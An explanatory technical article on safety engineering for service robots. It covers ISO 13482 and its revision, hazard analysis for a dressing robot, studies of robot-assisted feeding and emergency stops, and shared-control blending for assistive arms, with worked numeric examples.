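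The designer estimates the risk by judging how serious the injury would be, how often the user is exposed to the hazard, and whether she can avoid the harm. A broken hip at 80 is serious. She boards eight times in a 12-hour day, for about ten seconds each time, which counts as rare exposure. She can hardly avoid the harm because her weight is already behind her feet. For this combination, the risk graph gives performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

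The designer then specifies a safety function that can meet this level. The drive motors must not start until sensors in the seat and the footrest both register her weight, and the carrier must make a protective stop if she begins to stand up while it is moving. Level d usually requires two independent channels that check each other, so that one broken sensor can't let the motors start.

The required level changes with the design and the place of use:

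| Version of the carrier | Exposure | Can the passenger avoid the fall? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, brisk start | Rare | Hardly | d |
| At home, creeping start | Rare | Yes, in most cases | c |
| In a museum, boarding every few minutes, brisk start | Frequent | Hardly | e |
| In a museum, creeping start | Frequent | Yes, in most cases | d |

A gentler start thus lowers the demands on the electronics by one level. However, the figure behind a performance level describes failing parts. It doesn't cover how often healthy sensors lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the carrier misjudges one boarding in 10,000:

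wrong starts per hour = (8 ÷ 12) × (1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.000067

That rate of wrong starts is about 67 times the maximum dangerous failure rate allowed at performance level d. A fleet of 10,000 such carriers would make roughly 2,900 wrong starts a year, whereas component failures would disable the safety function at most 44 times a year, and rarely while someone was half seated.

To keep wrong decisions below the same limit, the carrier would have to decide wrongly in fewer than one in about 670,000 boardings. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about two million boardings without an error, and no maker will run a trial that large with people in their eighties.

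Also requiring the passenger to confirm by pressing a button looks attractive by comparison, but the benefit depends on whether her errors are independent of the seat sensor's. If they are, and she presses the button too early in one boarding out of a hundred, the two errors coincide only once in a million boardings. They may not be independent, because when she leans hard on the armrest to steady herself, she may mislead the sensor and hit the button with the same movement.

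### Stops, modes and manual control

In a factory, a protective stop is the usual response when a person comes too close. A home robot would make slow progress if it stopped whenever somebody walked past, so ISO 13482 also allows it to reach a safe state by adjusting its speed to the distance and relative speed of an obstacle, or by steering around it. The standard sets performance requirements for the control systems behind these functions, as it does for the protective stop.

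The draft second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), relies on general standards for emergency stops. It lists ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 as indispensable for its application, so their rules on the red button and the stop categories apply. But ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, meaning one for a particular kind of machine, and a type-C standard takes precedence where it deviates from a general one. ISO could therefore write a different stopping rule for a robot that supports a person's weight, although no standard can override the legal duty to fit an emergency stop.

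The draft also has separate clauses on wearable robots that lose power or shut down, on stability control, and on moving a robot in an emergency. The 2014 edition has no separate clause on moving the robot. A carer needs a way to do this if, for example, an arm has stopped against somebody's neck.

ISO 13482 distinguishes modes of operation by how much a person takes part. In autonomous mode, a robot might tidy up or prepare drinks with very little human interaction. In semi-autonomous mode, the user interacts with the robot frequently but controls it only indirectly. ISO's example is a passenger who chooses the general direction while the robot carrying them avoids obstacles and keeps its balance, which is a form of shared control. The 2024 draft adds clauses on manual and maintenance modes.

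Both editions have clauses on manual controls. The draft's clauses cover labelling, unintended operation, wireless or detachable controls, unauthorised use, and robots with more than one control. The last case arises in homes where the user has a switch on the headrest and the carer has a tablet.

### The second edition

Work on the revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. National bodies voted on a draft in late 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In mid-June 2026, ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition remained in force.

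The new edition extends the standard beyond personal robots to service robots in commercial use, so a robot that carries plates in a restaurant comes under the same standard as one that carries them at home. It still excludes medical devices. The 2024 draft also has a full chapter on wearable robots and new clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that ride in lifts.

The other large change is to functional safety, the engineering of control functions that people depend on for protection. The 2014 edition covers required safety performance in a two-page clause. The draft has a binding 17-page annex, followed by an example of deriving the required performance level from the estimated risk. It also has short clauses on judging the severity of harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. A small company with no safety department should find the draft easier to apply.

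The draft drops person carriers and has no requirements for transporting people. If the final text keeps that scope, ISO 13482 will no longer cover the case of the passenger who must be seated before the robot moves. The draft keeps the clause on autonomous decisions, with subsections on safe design, protective measures, instructions, and verification and validation.

BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482*, the proposal to revise the standard, gives the standard-makers' reasons for the revision. In 2014 the market was young and few people had experience with service robots in real use, so the first edition paid too little attention to the differences between types. It also didn't fully reflect which robot parts manufacturers could buy. The revision was to draw on what several manufacturers had learned while getting their robots certified. Adapting requirements to the parts market is sensible if nobody could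 meet the standard otherwise, but it also lets the state of the industry influence how much protection users get.

### Tasks that consist of contact

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021), from the University of the West of England, examined whether the usual methods of hazard analysis are adequate for a robot that has to touch a person for most of its task. It studied Baxter, a two-armed robot that dresses a person in a jacket or surgical gown. Baxter asks for spoken confirmation, grasps and positions the garment, and asks again at the end.

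One researcher applied two hazard analysis methods, SHARD and STPA, and another then judged how well they had worked. For SHARD, the researcher went through the robot's steps and considered what would happen if the robot left out a step, did something unwanted, acted too early or too late, or got a value wrong. This identified 105 hazards. STPA is a method for finding unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed, and the team used it to analyse the user's errors. It identified 41 hazards, and the serious ones included users losing their balance, getting tangled in the garment, blocking the robot's arm or changing their minds halfway.

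The team concluded that both methods identified many hazards correctly but could miss those involving the timing of joint movements, pets and relatives who get in the way, and effects that build up over months. For example, help that comes too often could make a person dependent on it. An engineer using either method would find that hazard only by happening to think of it, so the team proposed adding "periodically" to SHARD's list of prompts and having health professionals assess the results.

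The study also argues against emergency stops as a standard remedy. Safety rules often recommend them to protect against collisions, but a stop could harm someone the robot is dressing or helping to balance. In the jacket example, if the robot freezes with its grippers closed on the collar while both of the user's arms are in the sleeves behind their back, the user can't pull free or put out a hand to break a fall. A stop for this robot would at least have to open the grippers, and even that could be unsafe if the user is leaning on the garment.

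The analysis covers only one robot and a simplified sequence. The team based its case for the gaps on the literature and its own lists, which it did not compare with accidents or trials. Its claim that no standard gives guidance on contact as part of the task is also too strong. ISO/TR 23482-2, published two years earlier, advises makers to separate intended from unintended contact, to plan how the robot engages and lets go, and to keep intended contact free of pain and discomfort. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 also has a clause on force control for this purpose.

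The study makes a stronger case when it asks for safe contact as a performance requirement, which a robot would have to demonstrate that it meets. "Without pain or discomfort" is a goal, but a designer needs a force limit in newtons. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts.

### Whose body sets the limits

Limits on force and speed also depend on whose body the designers have in mind. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that setting these limits is partly a value judgement. Somebody has to choose whose gait counts as normal and whose idea of acceptable risk goes into the standard. Lee says the working groups don't systematically include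 older people, who are often the main intended users of care robots.

Lee also criticises the method of testing the machine alone. The person and the robot react to each other, so safety depends on both, and such tests will miss some dangers. For example, an old man who steps back from an approaching robot may fall even if it never touches him. In Lee's view, ISO 13482 acknowledges such hazards but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them.

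The point about enforcement is misplaced because governments, not standards bodies, have the power to enforce standards. The point about test methods is better, although the 2024 draft does contain methods for evaluating braking distance and for robots that board lifts, where an engineer can measure the result with a tape measure or stopwatch. A test for a robot's effect on a frightened person is much harder to write. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve wellbeing, finds that the 2014 edition doesn't appear to address psychological and emotional safety, though both editions do have clauses on stress.

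Standard-makers have a reasonable case for leaving so much to risk assessment, because hazards differ from robot to robot. A fixed force limit that suits a robot handing over a cup could prevent another from pulling a sleeve over an elbow. BSI notes that consumer representatives helped develop the first edition, which partly answers Lee, although a consumer representative isn't necessarily old or disabled.

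Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, defends the voluntary system in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), a report on safety standards for humanoids. She says that countries can adopt an ISO standard as their own, which saves companies from redesigning a robot for each market, and that companies have little choice but to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification. She adds that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. The 2020 review of ISO 13482 confirmed the 2014 text unchanged, and the replacement was still awaiting approval in 2026. Franklin's committee is writing a separate standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright, and its scope is meant not to overlap with ISO 13482.

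Research is also slow to fill the gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that most focus on physical safety and fewer on standards or on social and ethical questions.

In 2014, ISO wrote that future editions might include more complete numeric data for children, elderly people and pregnant women. The 2024 draft still refers makers to general machinery standards for figures such as how fast parts of the body approach a machine. A footnote tells makers to consider whether those figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

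## Robots that feed people who cannot use their hands

A feeding robot brings a fork or spoon to the user's face about 15 to 30 times in a meal, and the user usually can't push the arm away. Engineers have built such machines since the 1970s. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one with a pedal-controlled spoon, which the user filled by pushing food with a rod attached to the head. Companies have sold several table-mounted feeding robots in the last two decades, but only the Obi and the Neater Eater remain on the market. The others may have failed because they relied on fixed movements, which missed or dropped food and strained users' necks.

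The Obi costs about $8,600, while research systems built around a wheelchair arm cost about $50,000. The research systems have cameras and force sensors that locate the food and the face, so their software can make decisions that the user, or whoever sets up the robot, makes with the Obi.

### One bite, from the plate to the mouth

On the Obi, the user picks one of four compartments with a switch and requests a bite. The robot does not detect food or faces, so it scoops with a stored movement and takes the spoon to a position a carer has set beforehand. The user then has to reach the spoon with their mouth. The user can also stop and restart the arm.

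Research systems divide the work in several ways. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues fed people with a Jaco arm that could run in different modes. Nanavati and colleagues used the same make of arm with an app that runs on the user's own phone or tablet.

| Step | Bhattacharjee and colleagues, low autonomy | Bhattacharjee and colleagues, full autonomy | Nanavati and colleagues, default settings |
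|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the food | User | User, or the robot at random | User |
| Picking it up | User chooses an upright or tilted fork | Robot chooses | Robot chooses |
| Approaching the mouth | User says when | Robot goes when it sees an open mouth | User says when |
| Presenting the food | User chooses a level or tilted fork | Robot chooses | Robot stops at a distance the user has set |
| Withdrawing | Robot | Robot, after a fixed wait | User says when |

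In the app, the user taps a piece of food in the camera image and chooses from three possible outlines drawn by the software. The robot then selects one of seven ways to move the fork, and its choices improve as it records which ones worked. After trying to pick up the food, the arm stops at a resting position. The user sends it onward or, if the fork is empty, back to the plate. The arm stops again where its camera can see the user's face, then moves in a straight line to the mouth.

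A feeding robot can stop outside the lips if the user can lean forward. Two of the ten people who came to Bhattacharjee's laboratory had little or no neck movement, so the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. The timing of the arm's withdrawal matters much more in that case, because the user can't chew until it leaves, whereas an arm outside the lips can wait as long as the user likes.

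### Whether users want more autonomy

Bhattacharjee's team wanted to know if people prefer a robot that makes more of these decisions. Ten wheelchair users aged 28 to 57 ate pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe in the laboratory, and eight other disabled people judged videos of an actor. Besides the low-autonomy mode, participants saw three versions in which the robot took over one decision each: how to pick up the food, when to approach, or how to present the fork. Each version ran once correctly and once with a deliberate error, which the robot corrected on its next try.

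The differences between the autonomy levels were not statistically significant. Participants thought that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy, but handing one decision to the robot didn't noticeably reduce the effort. They did not clearly prefer the partly autonomous versions for daily use, and they tended to feel more in control with low autonomy than with a version that made errors.

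The study had only ten participants and one trial per version, so it could easily have missed a real preference. Participants had used full autonomy only in an earlier set of trials, so they had to compare each version with it from memory. The individual comments are more informative. One participant with a very high spinal injury wanted to give a single command and leave everything except the speed to the robot. Another liked autonomy until something went wrong, and suggested that the robot then ask how to proceed. The six people with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on the questions about control and effort, and on average across all the autonomy questions.

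Even the low-autonomy mode automated most of the feeding task. Trials in the study took one and a half minutes on average. One participant, who had access to a Kinova arm without autonomous functions, estimated that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes.

Participants said they would accept a robot that failed to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and failed to deliver it about 25 per cent of the time. None noticed the deliberate timing error, in which the robot started moving towards the mouth five seconds late.

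### Meals outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues took their system to a campus cafeteria, a conference room and offices. Five people who need help eating each ate a meal of their choice, as did a sixth who had helped design the robot. One researcher ate with them, another took notes, and a third watched the software, ready to stop it.

| Participant | How they operated the app | Successful pick-ups | Problems the user solved | Interventions by researchers | Median time per bite |
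|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Voice | 15 of 19 | 8 | 1 | 2 min 26 s |
| P2 | Stylus | 24 of 37 | 2 | 10 | 1 min 10 s |
| P3 | Stylus | 31 of 45 | 7 | 7 | 1 min |
| P4 | Touch | 30 of 34 | 22 | 3 | 1 min 10 s |
| P5 | Touch | 23 of 29 | 5 | 1 | 1 min 15 s |
| Co-designer | Mouth joystick | 14 of 18 | 3 | 2 | 1 min 41 s |

Across the six meals, the arm picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75 per cent. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), a summary for the public, gives the rate as around 80 per cent, which is a little high. Nanavati's team treats 80 per cent as good enough for practical use and cites the 2020 study for that figure, although participants in that study were willing to accept a 30 per cent failure rate. One of the six meals reached 80 per cent, and four reached 70. Delivery was more reliable. The arm stopped where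 the user could eat the bite 94 per cent of the time for P1 and every time for the others.

Users solved 47 problems through the app, and researchers stepped in 24 times, for example to move the plate, straighten the fork in the gripper or restart the software. The first number is inflated because full-screen pop-ups kept interrupting the app on participant P4's phone. Without P4, users solved 25 problems and researchers stepped in 21 times. Users were still far from eating without researchers' help, but the team had not shown these first-time users how to steer the arm or adjust its positions.

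Five of the six participants were confident they would remain safe. Usability ratings ranged from F to A+. P3, who can sometimes feed himself with another technique, gave the F but thought the robot would help people who can't.

The co-designer, Jonathan Ko, who is paralysed in all four limbs, then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. Working by itself, the robot delivered at least 80 per cent of the bites in six meals and picked up at least 80 per cent in five. He steered the arm for part of the remaining bites. Reflections on his forehead interfered with face detection, so he once had a carer put a cap on his head. When the lighting was too poor for the robot to find his face reliably, he didn't want it approaching his eyes on its own. He changed the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint brought the fork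 to his mouth, which let him control the whole approach with one button.

An occupational therapist judged that Ko's independence at meals had risen from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a carer stays on standby and helps occasionally. One of his carers did laundry while he ate. He couldn't eat while working, because he types by dictation, which he can't do with his mouth full, and he had to watch the robot. He also couldn't adjust the arm to approach from below his line of sight. Ko knew the system well and researchers attended every meal, so the trial shows how much an expert user can do with the controls. A new user would probably manage less.

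In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) aimed to make a feeding robot easier to adapt. They consulted 19 people who receive care, then tested the system at home with two users, who ate three meals each. An occupational therapist who had never seen the system also tried it. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), a study of robot feeding at meals with other people, users state a preference in speech or text, and a language model turns it into a change in the robot's behaviour tree, a branching plan of its actions. Users can also create their own gestures as commands. Jenamani and colleagues write that all the users managed to adapt the robot to their needs. This is encouraging for control, since the user can change a rule once instead of correcting the robot at every bite. But six meals are too few to show how often such a change has an effect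 that the user didn't intend.

Earlier work had a similar scale. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports trials of the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels that places food inside the mouth, with nine people who have motor impairments. The robot also completed 70 feeding movements without an anomaly over three days in one man's home. Nearly half of user studies on robots that give physical help have no disabled participants, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024).

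### Learning when to ask

By default, the user of Nanavati's app gives at least five inputs per bite: they tap the food, choose an outline and approve three movements. The most anyone ate in the campus trial was 31 bites, which would take 155 inputs even if every pick-up succeeded. If the user lets the app continue by itself after each movement, they give two inputs per bite, or 62 for 31 bites, but the robot then relies on its own detection of the food on the fork and the face in front of it.

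A robot could also ask only when it is unsure. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for picking up food the robot hasn't seen before. They treat the task as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which a program looks at the situation, chooses one of several actions and finds out only how well that action worked. The robot looks at a picture of the food and chooses among six ways to angle and turn the fork. It can also choose a seventh action, asking the user which of the six to use.

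For each way of using the fork, the robot has an estimate of the chance of success and a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks with experience. It compares the two actions with the highest estimates, taking an optimistic view of the second-best and a pessimistic view of the best:

gap = (second-best estimate + its margin) − (best estimate − its margin)

The robot asks if

gap > w × predicted workload,

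where w sets how heavily the user's effort counts. A large gap means that the action that looks best may well be the wrong one, so an answer is likely to help.

The following numbers are invented. For a slice of banana, the robot estimates a 0.55 chance of success with a tilted fork, with a margin of 0.20, and a 0.50 chance with an upright fork, with a margin of 0.25. The gap is (0.50 + 0.25) − (0.55 − 0.20) = 0.40. If the predicted workload is 0.30 and w is 1, the robot asks the user, because the gap is larger than the workload. For a carrot, it estimates 0.85 for the best action, with a margin of 0.05, and 0.60 for the second-best, with a margin of 0.10. The gap is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Later in the meal, after the user has answered several questions, the predicted workload has risen to 0.45. For a slice of banana with the same estimates, the robot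 now uses the tilted fork without asking, because the gap of 0.40 is smaller than the workload.

The time saved also justifies asking the user about the banana but not the carrot. Suppose the user's answer raises the chance of success to 0.90, each attempt takes a minute, and answering takes ten seconds. With the answer, the robot needs an average of 1.1 attempts at the banana instead of 1.8, which saves about 42 seconds. For the carrot, the answer saves only about 4 seconds, less than it takes to give.

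The gap measures how uncertain the robot is about which action is best, which is not quite the same as how much asking would help. If the robot predicts with little uncertainty that all six actions will nearly always fail on a piece of wet melon, the gap is close to zero and it won't ask. Choosing among those six wouldn't help, but the user might have said "cut it smaller" or "leave it".

To predict workload, Banerjee's team ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. Participants added numbers or transcribed a video while a "robot" interrupted them every minute or two. Each time, they had to answer a multiple-choice question, draw a box around a piece of food, or explain a failure. They rated the demand, time pressure and effort, and the team combined these ratings into a score between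 0 and 1. The average was 0.40 for the group with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference.

In a test, a real robot arm served banana, carrot and cantaloupe to 19 people. The selective method had a 26 per cent higher success rate than a robot that never asked, and it increased the users' workload 47 per cent less than a robot that always asked. In most trials it asked about the banana and handled the other two foods without asking.

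Only one of the 19 had a severe mobility limitation, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis. This person rated the workload as low whether the robot asked or not, perhaps because they frequently ask for help in daily life. In simulation, however, when the team used a workload model based on the people with real or simulated limitations, the robot asked questions about only a third of the foods. It succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts on average, hardly better than the 29 per cent it achieved without asking. With a model based on non-disabled people, it asked questions about 87 per cent of the foods and succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts. A robot that uses a group average to spare disabled users effort may therefore take decisions away from people who would gladly make them. Letting each user set w would be a simple remedy.

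The method also suits picking up food because a wrong guess about the banana does little harm, and the robot can try again. The formula does not account for the injury the robot may cause if it wrongly guesses that the user is ready for a fork in the mouth.

### Control without commands

A robot can ask even fewer questions by reading signals that people give anyway. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit control and analyses users' comments on two feeding systems that use it.

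The first, WAFFLE, decides when to bring the next bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone, which pick up head movements, chewing and speech. The arm advances along its path when the user seems ready and pauses when they seem busy. Fifteen people without motor impairments tried it on an Obi, and two people with impairments used it at home with a Kinova arm (*WAFFLE*, 2025). Participants compared it with a robot that waited for an open mouth and one that fed them at fixed intervals.

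The second system, CRAFTT, adjusts the arm's speed and how far from the face it stops, based on an estimate of the user's comfort. The software makes this estimate from small facial expressions, head movements and gaze recorded by a camera. The 26 participants, none of whom had impairments, compared CRAFTT with a robot that didn't adapt.

Most users felt in control. Gupta's team found that 11 of 15 relevant responses about WAFFLE, and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT, linked a feeling of control to the robot's reactions. One of the two disabled WAFFLE users said, "I'm in control of the meal." People liked being able to talk without managing the robot. Some CRAFTT users were pleased that the robot came closer, and others that it stayed further away.

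A minority preferred an explicit signal. One WAFFLE participant liked the open-mouth version because it relied on a clear cue, and another found that they had to think of something to do to delay the arm. When the system failed to detect that a participant was still chewing, they had to watch it more closely, and some felt they had to sit unnaturally still.

These figures are limited evidence about disabled users, because only two of the 43 participants had impairments. In addition, only one researcher per system sorted the comments, and the CRAFTT participants had only been asked which robot they would choose and why. Gupta and colleagues define the sense of control as the perception that one's behaviour influences the robot, which is easier to achieve than the ability to make it do something specific. One CRAFTT participant "really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but a frown that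 slows the arm is not an emergency stop. The team suggests combining implicit control with an explicit safety override.

### Stops for someone who can't press a button

Nanavati and colleagues placed an emergency stop within each user's reach and connected it through a standard 3.5-millimetre plug. Many switches for disabled people use this plug, so one operated by the head, chin or foot can replace a hand-operated button. A program checks 60 times a second that the switch is connected and that nobody has pressed it. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second, so a loose cable also stops it. However, the signal goes through an ordinary laptop, and a manufacturer would find it hard to show that this is as reliable as ISO 13850 requires.

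The best trigger depends on what the user can move and on whether the mouth is free.

| Trigger | As the fork approaches | With the fork in the mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot switch | Works if the user has reliable movement there | Works equally well |
| Head switch | Works, unless the user has to turn far to reach it | Turning the head may push the fork into the cheek |
| Sip-and-puff tube or mouth joystick | Works if it is within reach of the lips | Hardly usable |
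| Voice | Works in a quiet room, if the user isn't chewing or coughing | Hardly usable |
| Force on the fork | Works only once the fork touches something | Works without a switch, but ordinary biting also causes force |

Several of Bhattacharjee's participants used a head button or a sip-and-puff device, which they operated by sucking on or blowing into a tube. For someone who can move their neck a little, a switch behind the head has the advantage that pressing back on it also moves the mouth away from the fork.

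Participants preferred to order bites by voice when they ate alone, but voice makes a poor emergency stop. Every command in that study began with "Alexa, ask the robot to". A single word would be quicker, but speech recognition can fail in a noisy room, and someone who is coughing may be unable to say even one word. In the campus trial, people who used their voice or a mouth joystick couldn't operate the app while they chewed or talked.

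A stop that requires no deliberate signal has to cover these gaps. Nanavati's robot aborts its approach to the face if the force on the fork exceeds 1 newton, roughly the weight of 100 grams. It allows up to 50 newtons when pushing the fork into food. The force limit can act faster than a person, since near the face the fork travels most of the available distance before a person can react. However, the limit works only after the fork has touched something.

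An arm that needs the user's approval to continue can wait until a cough is over, but a user whose arm continues automatically has to pause it while coughing. A robot that takes an open mouth as its cue has a worse problem, because people open their mouths to cough and could set it off. WAFFLE's microphone might pick up the cough and hold the arm back, though its designers built the system around chewing and talking. Requiring two cues together, such as an open mouth and a still head for one second, would make a false start less likely on either system.

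Spasms can prevent the user from pressing a switch or make them press it by accident. An accidental stop does little harm if the user can easily restart the meal. A missed stop is more serious, especially with an arm that enters the mouth. Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* describes a robot from Cornell University whose designers expected spasms during the approach and even with the utensil in the mouth. The robot tracks the mouth continuously and adjusts to sudden movements. Older systems detect the face's position only once and don't account for later movement.

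### A second button for the carer

A carer in the room should have their own way to stop the robot. They may see food slipping off the fork or notice that the user has gone pale, and they can act when a spasm prevents the user from acting. In the trials, an operator sat beside Bhattacharjee's robot with the means to stop it, and a researcher monitored the software at each of Ko's meals. The good impressions of safety from these trials therefore come from meals where at least two people could stop the robot.

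If a second button can start the arm as well as stop it, a carer in a hurry can set the pace of the meal, which many users hope to escape. The carer's button should only stop the arm, and the user should give the command to continue once the carer has reset it. The design also can't depend on the carer, because someone doing laundry in the next room won't see a fork approaching the user's eye. A wireless button would help them only if an alarm alerted them to press it.

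### Freezing and withdrawing

Holding still may be the wrong response to a stop command when the fork is in the user's mouth. A user who starts coughing can't close their mouth or bend forward without pushing against the fork, and can't remove it by hand. Before a carer can help, they have to move an arm that is holding its position. Cutting the power to a Jaco arm doesn't solve this, because the arm would sink and press the fork down on the user's lower teeth. A rigid fork is also dangerous if a spasm throws the user's head forward, even when the arm has stopped.

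Withdrawing the fork removes the object that causes these problems, but it can also injure the user. They may have clamped their teeth on the fork, or turned their head so that a straight path out would scrape the cheek. The arm should move back slowly in line with the mouth's current direction and pull with only a small force. If it meets resistance, it should stop pulling and yield to the user's movements while still carrying its own weight. This recommendation is based on mechanical reasoning, and a manufacturer would have to test the details with users who have different bites and spasms.

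One press should be enough to make the robot arm retreat fully from the user's mouth. In Nanavati's app, pausing leaves the arm in place and brings up a choice of what to do next. That is useful above the plate, but at the mouth it requires a second input when the user may be least able to give one. The emergency stop clause in the European Machinery Regulation leaves room for the better design, a one-press retreat, because it provides for safeguard movements where they are necessary. Park, Kim and colleagues (2016) had already designed corrective actions that either the user or the robot could trigger, for an early PR2 feeder described in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*.

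The retreat should end with the arm to one side of the user. Withdrawing the fork does not clear food already stuck in the throat, and a carer helping a choking user needs space in front of and behind the user.

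## Arms and wheelchairs that share the steering with the user

A feeding robot makes much the same movement at every bite, so its maker can plan most of the path in advance. The user of a wheelchair-mounted arm may want to open a drawer, pick a phone off the floor and pour cereal. No stored movement covers all these tasks, so the user has to steer the arm, often with the joystick or head switch that also drives the wheelchair.

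### Six directions on a two-axis joystick

To grasp a cup, a robot hand must reach the right place at the right angle. The place takes three numbers (forward, sideways and up) and the angle takes three more (pitch, yaw and roll). An arm needs at least six joints to set all six independently, and a seventh lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays still. *Clinical Activities*, an account by the Assistive Robotics Lab at the University of Central Florida of its own trials, describes an arm with only four joints that could not hold an object at a constant angle while carrying it back to the user.

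Even when software works out the joint movements, as on the Jaco, a joystick with two axes can command only two of the hand's six directions at a time. The user has to switch modes to control the others and the gripper. A sip-and-puff straw has only one axis, so its user needs six modes for the hand alone, according to *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020).

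Pouring water illustrates the difficulty. As the jug tilts, its spout moves, so the hand has to shift to keep the spout above the glass. If tilting and shifting belong to different modes, the user has to tilt the jug a little, switch modes, shift the hand, switch back and tilt again, while the water keeps running.

Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, cite an earlier study by Herlant and colleagues in which people spent about 18 per cent of their task time switching modes. Herlant's team also interviewed three people who used a Jaco arm every day. Because of the constant switching, they had stopped using it for basic tasks such as eating and relied on carers instead. Rupp and Behal (2022), in *Cyber Human Interaction*, add that people with reduced working memory may struggle to work through nested menus.

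An arm could offer more help when its user is struggling if it could detect the difficulty. To find signs of it, Nejati Javaremi and Argall had eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without use a Kinova arm for tasks such as pouring cereal and unscrewing a jar lid. Those who switched modes more often tended to find the task harder, but the correlation was only 0.26 in the injured group and 0.49 in the other. In the injured group, switching accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in difficulty, so an arm that intervened whenever its user switched often would regularly interfere with people who were doing fine. Jerky movement of the robot's hand was a better sign, with correlations of 0.47 in the injured group and 0.65 in the other.

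Some forms of shared control leave the user's commands unchanged but give the user fewer things to control. In the simplest form that Kronhardt and colleagues describe, the software switches modes automatically. Templates for particular tasks go further. While the user pours, for example, the software keeps the bottle's mouth above the container, and the user controls only the tilt. In another design, the software plans the path in segments, and the user sets the speed and decides when to start the next segment. Blending instead mixes the user's command with the robot's in every movement.

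### The blending rule

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) × u_user + α × u_robot

Here u is the command sent to the arm, and α is the robot's share of the steering, from 0 (the user steers alone) to 1 (the robot steers alone).

Suppose the user pushes the hand towards a cup at +0.20 metres per second, while the planner wants to go the other way at 0.10 metres per second, perhaps because it is aiming for a different cup. With α = 0.3, the arm moves at

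u = 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × (−0.10) = 0.14 − 0.03 = +0.11 metres per second.

| Robot's share α | Speed of the arm | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 m/s | The arm obeys |
| 0.3 | +0.11 m/s | The arm is sluggish |
| 0.5 | +0.05 m/s | The arm crawls |
| 2/3 | 0 | The arm stands still |
| 0.8 | −0.04 m/s | The arm backs away from the cup |
| 1 | −0.10 m/s | The joystick has no effect |

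At α = 2/3, the arm stays still even though the user is pushing the joystick and the motors are working. Without a message on a screen, the user can't tell this apart from a loose cable. Above 2/3, the arm moves against the user's input.

The point at which the arm stalls also depends on how hard the user can push. In general it is

α = u_user ÷ (u_user + opposing speed of the robot).

A person with weak hands who can push the joystick only a quarter as far commands 0.05 metres per second, and the arm stalls at α = 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 1/3. A setting that leaves an able-bodied tester in control can therefore take control away from the person who needs the arm. A designer can avoid this by scaling each user's commands to their strongest push before blending them with the robot's.

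A weighted sum of two good plans can be a bad plan. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, weighting the two equally leads straight into the vase.

### How the robot sets its share

In many systems α changes from moment to moment. The software estimates the probability of each goal the user might have, updates the estimates with every command, and helps more as one goal becomes more likely than the others, as Farhadi and colleagues explain in their review.

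The following numbers are invented. A red cup and a blue cup stand at opposite ends of a table, and the software initially gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the one the user wants. In its model, a push towards the red cup is three times as likely when the user wants the red cup as when the user wants the blue one. After two such pushes, the odds are 9 to 1, so the red cup has a probability p of 0.9. The robot's share of control is α = 2p − 1, which gives no help at even odds and full control at certainty. Here, α is 0.8.

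But the user wants the blue cup and was only steering around a teapot. When she steers towards the blue cup, the arm moves away from it at 0.04 metres per second, as in the table. Her push also counts as evidence of which cup she wants, so the odds fall to 3 to 1. That lowers α to 0.5, and the arm starts to move slowly in her direction. Another push makes the odds even, which lowers α to 0 and gives her full control of the arm again.

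In this example she recovers after two readings, which could take a fraction of a second. Recovery takes longer if the software also treats the arm's position as evidence of her goal, because the arm's own drift towards the red cup then strengthens the wrong guess. She may never recover if her real goal isn't on the list. If she wants to push a saucer aside, the software still divides all the probability between the two cups and may become confident about one of them. A simple precaution would be to add a "something else" option to the list, for which the software gives no help.

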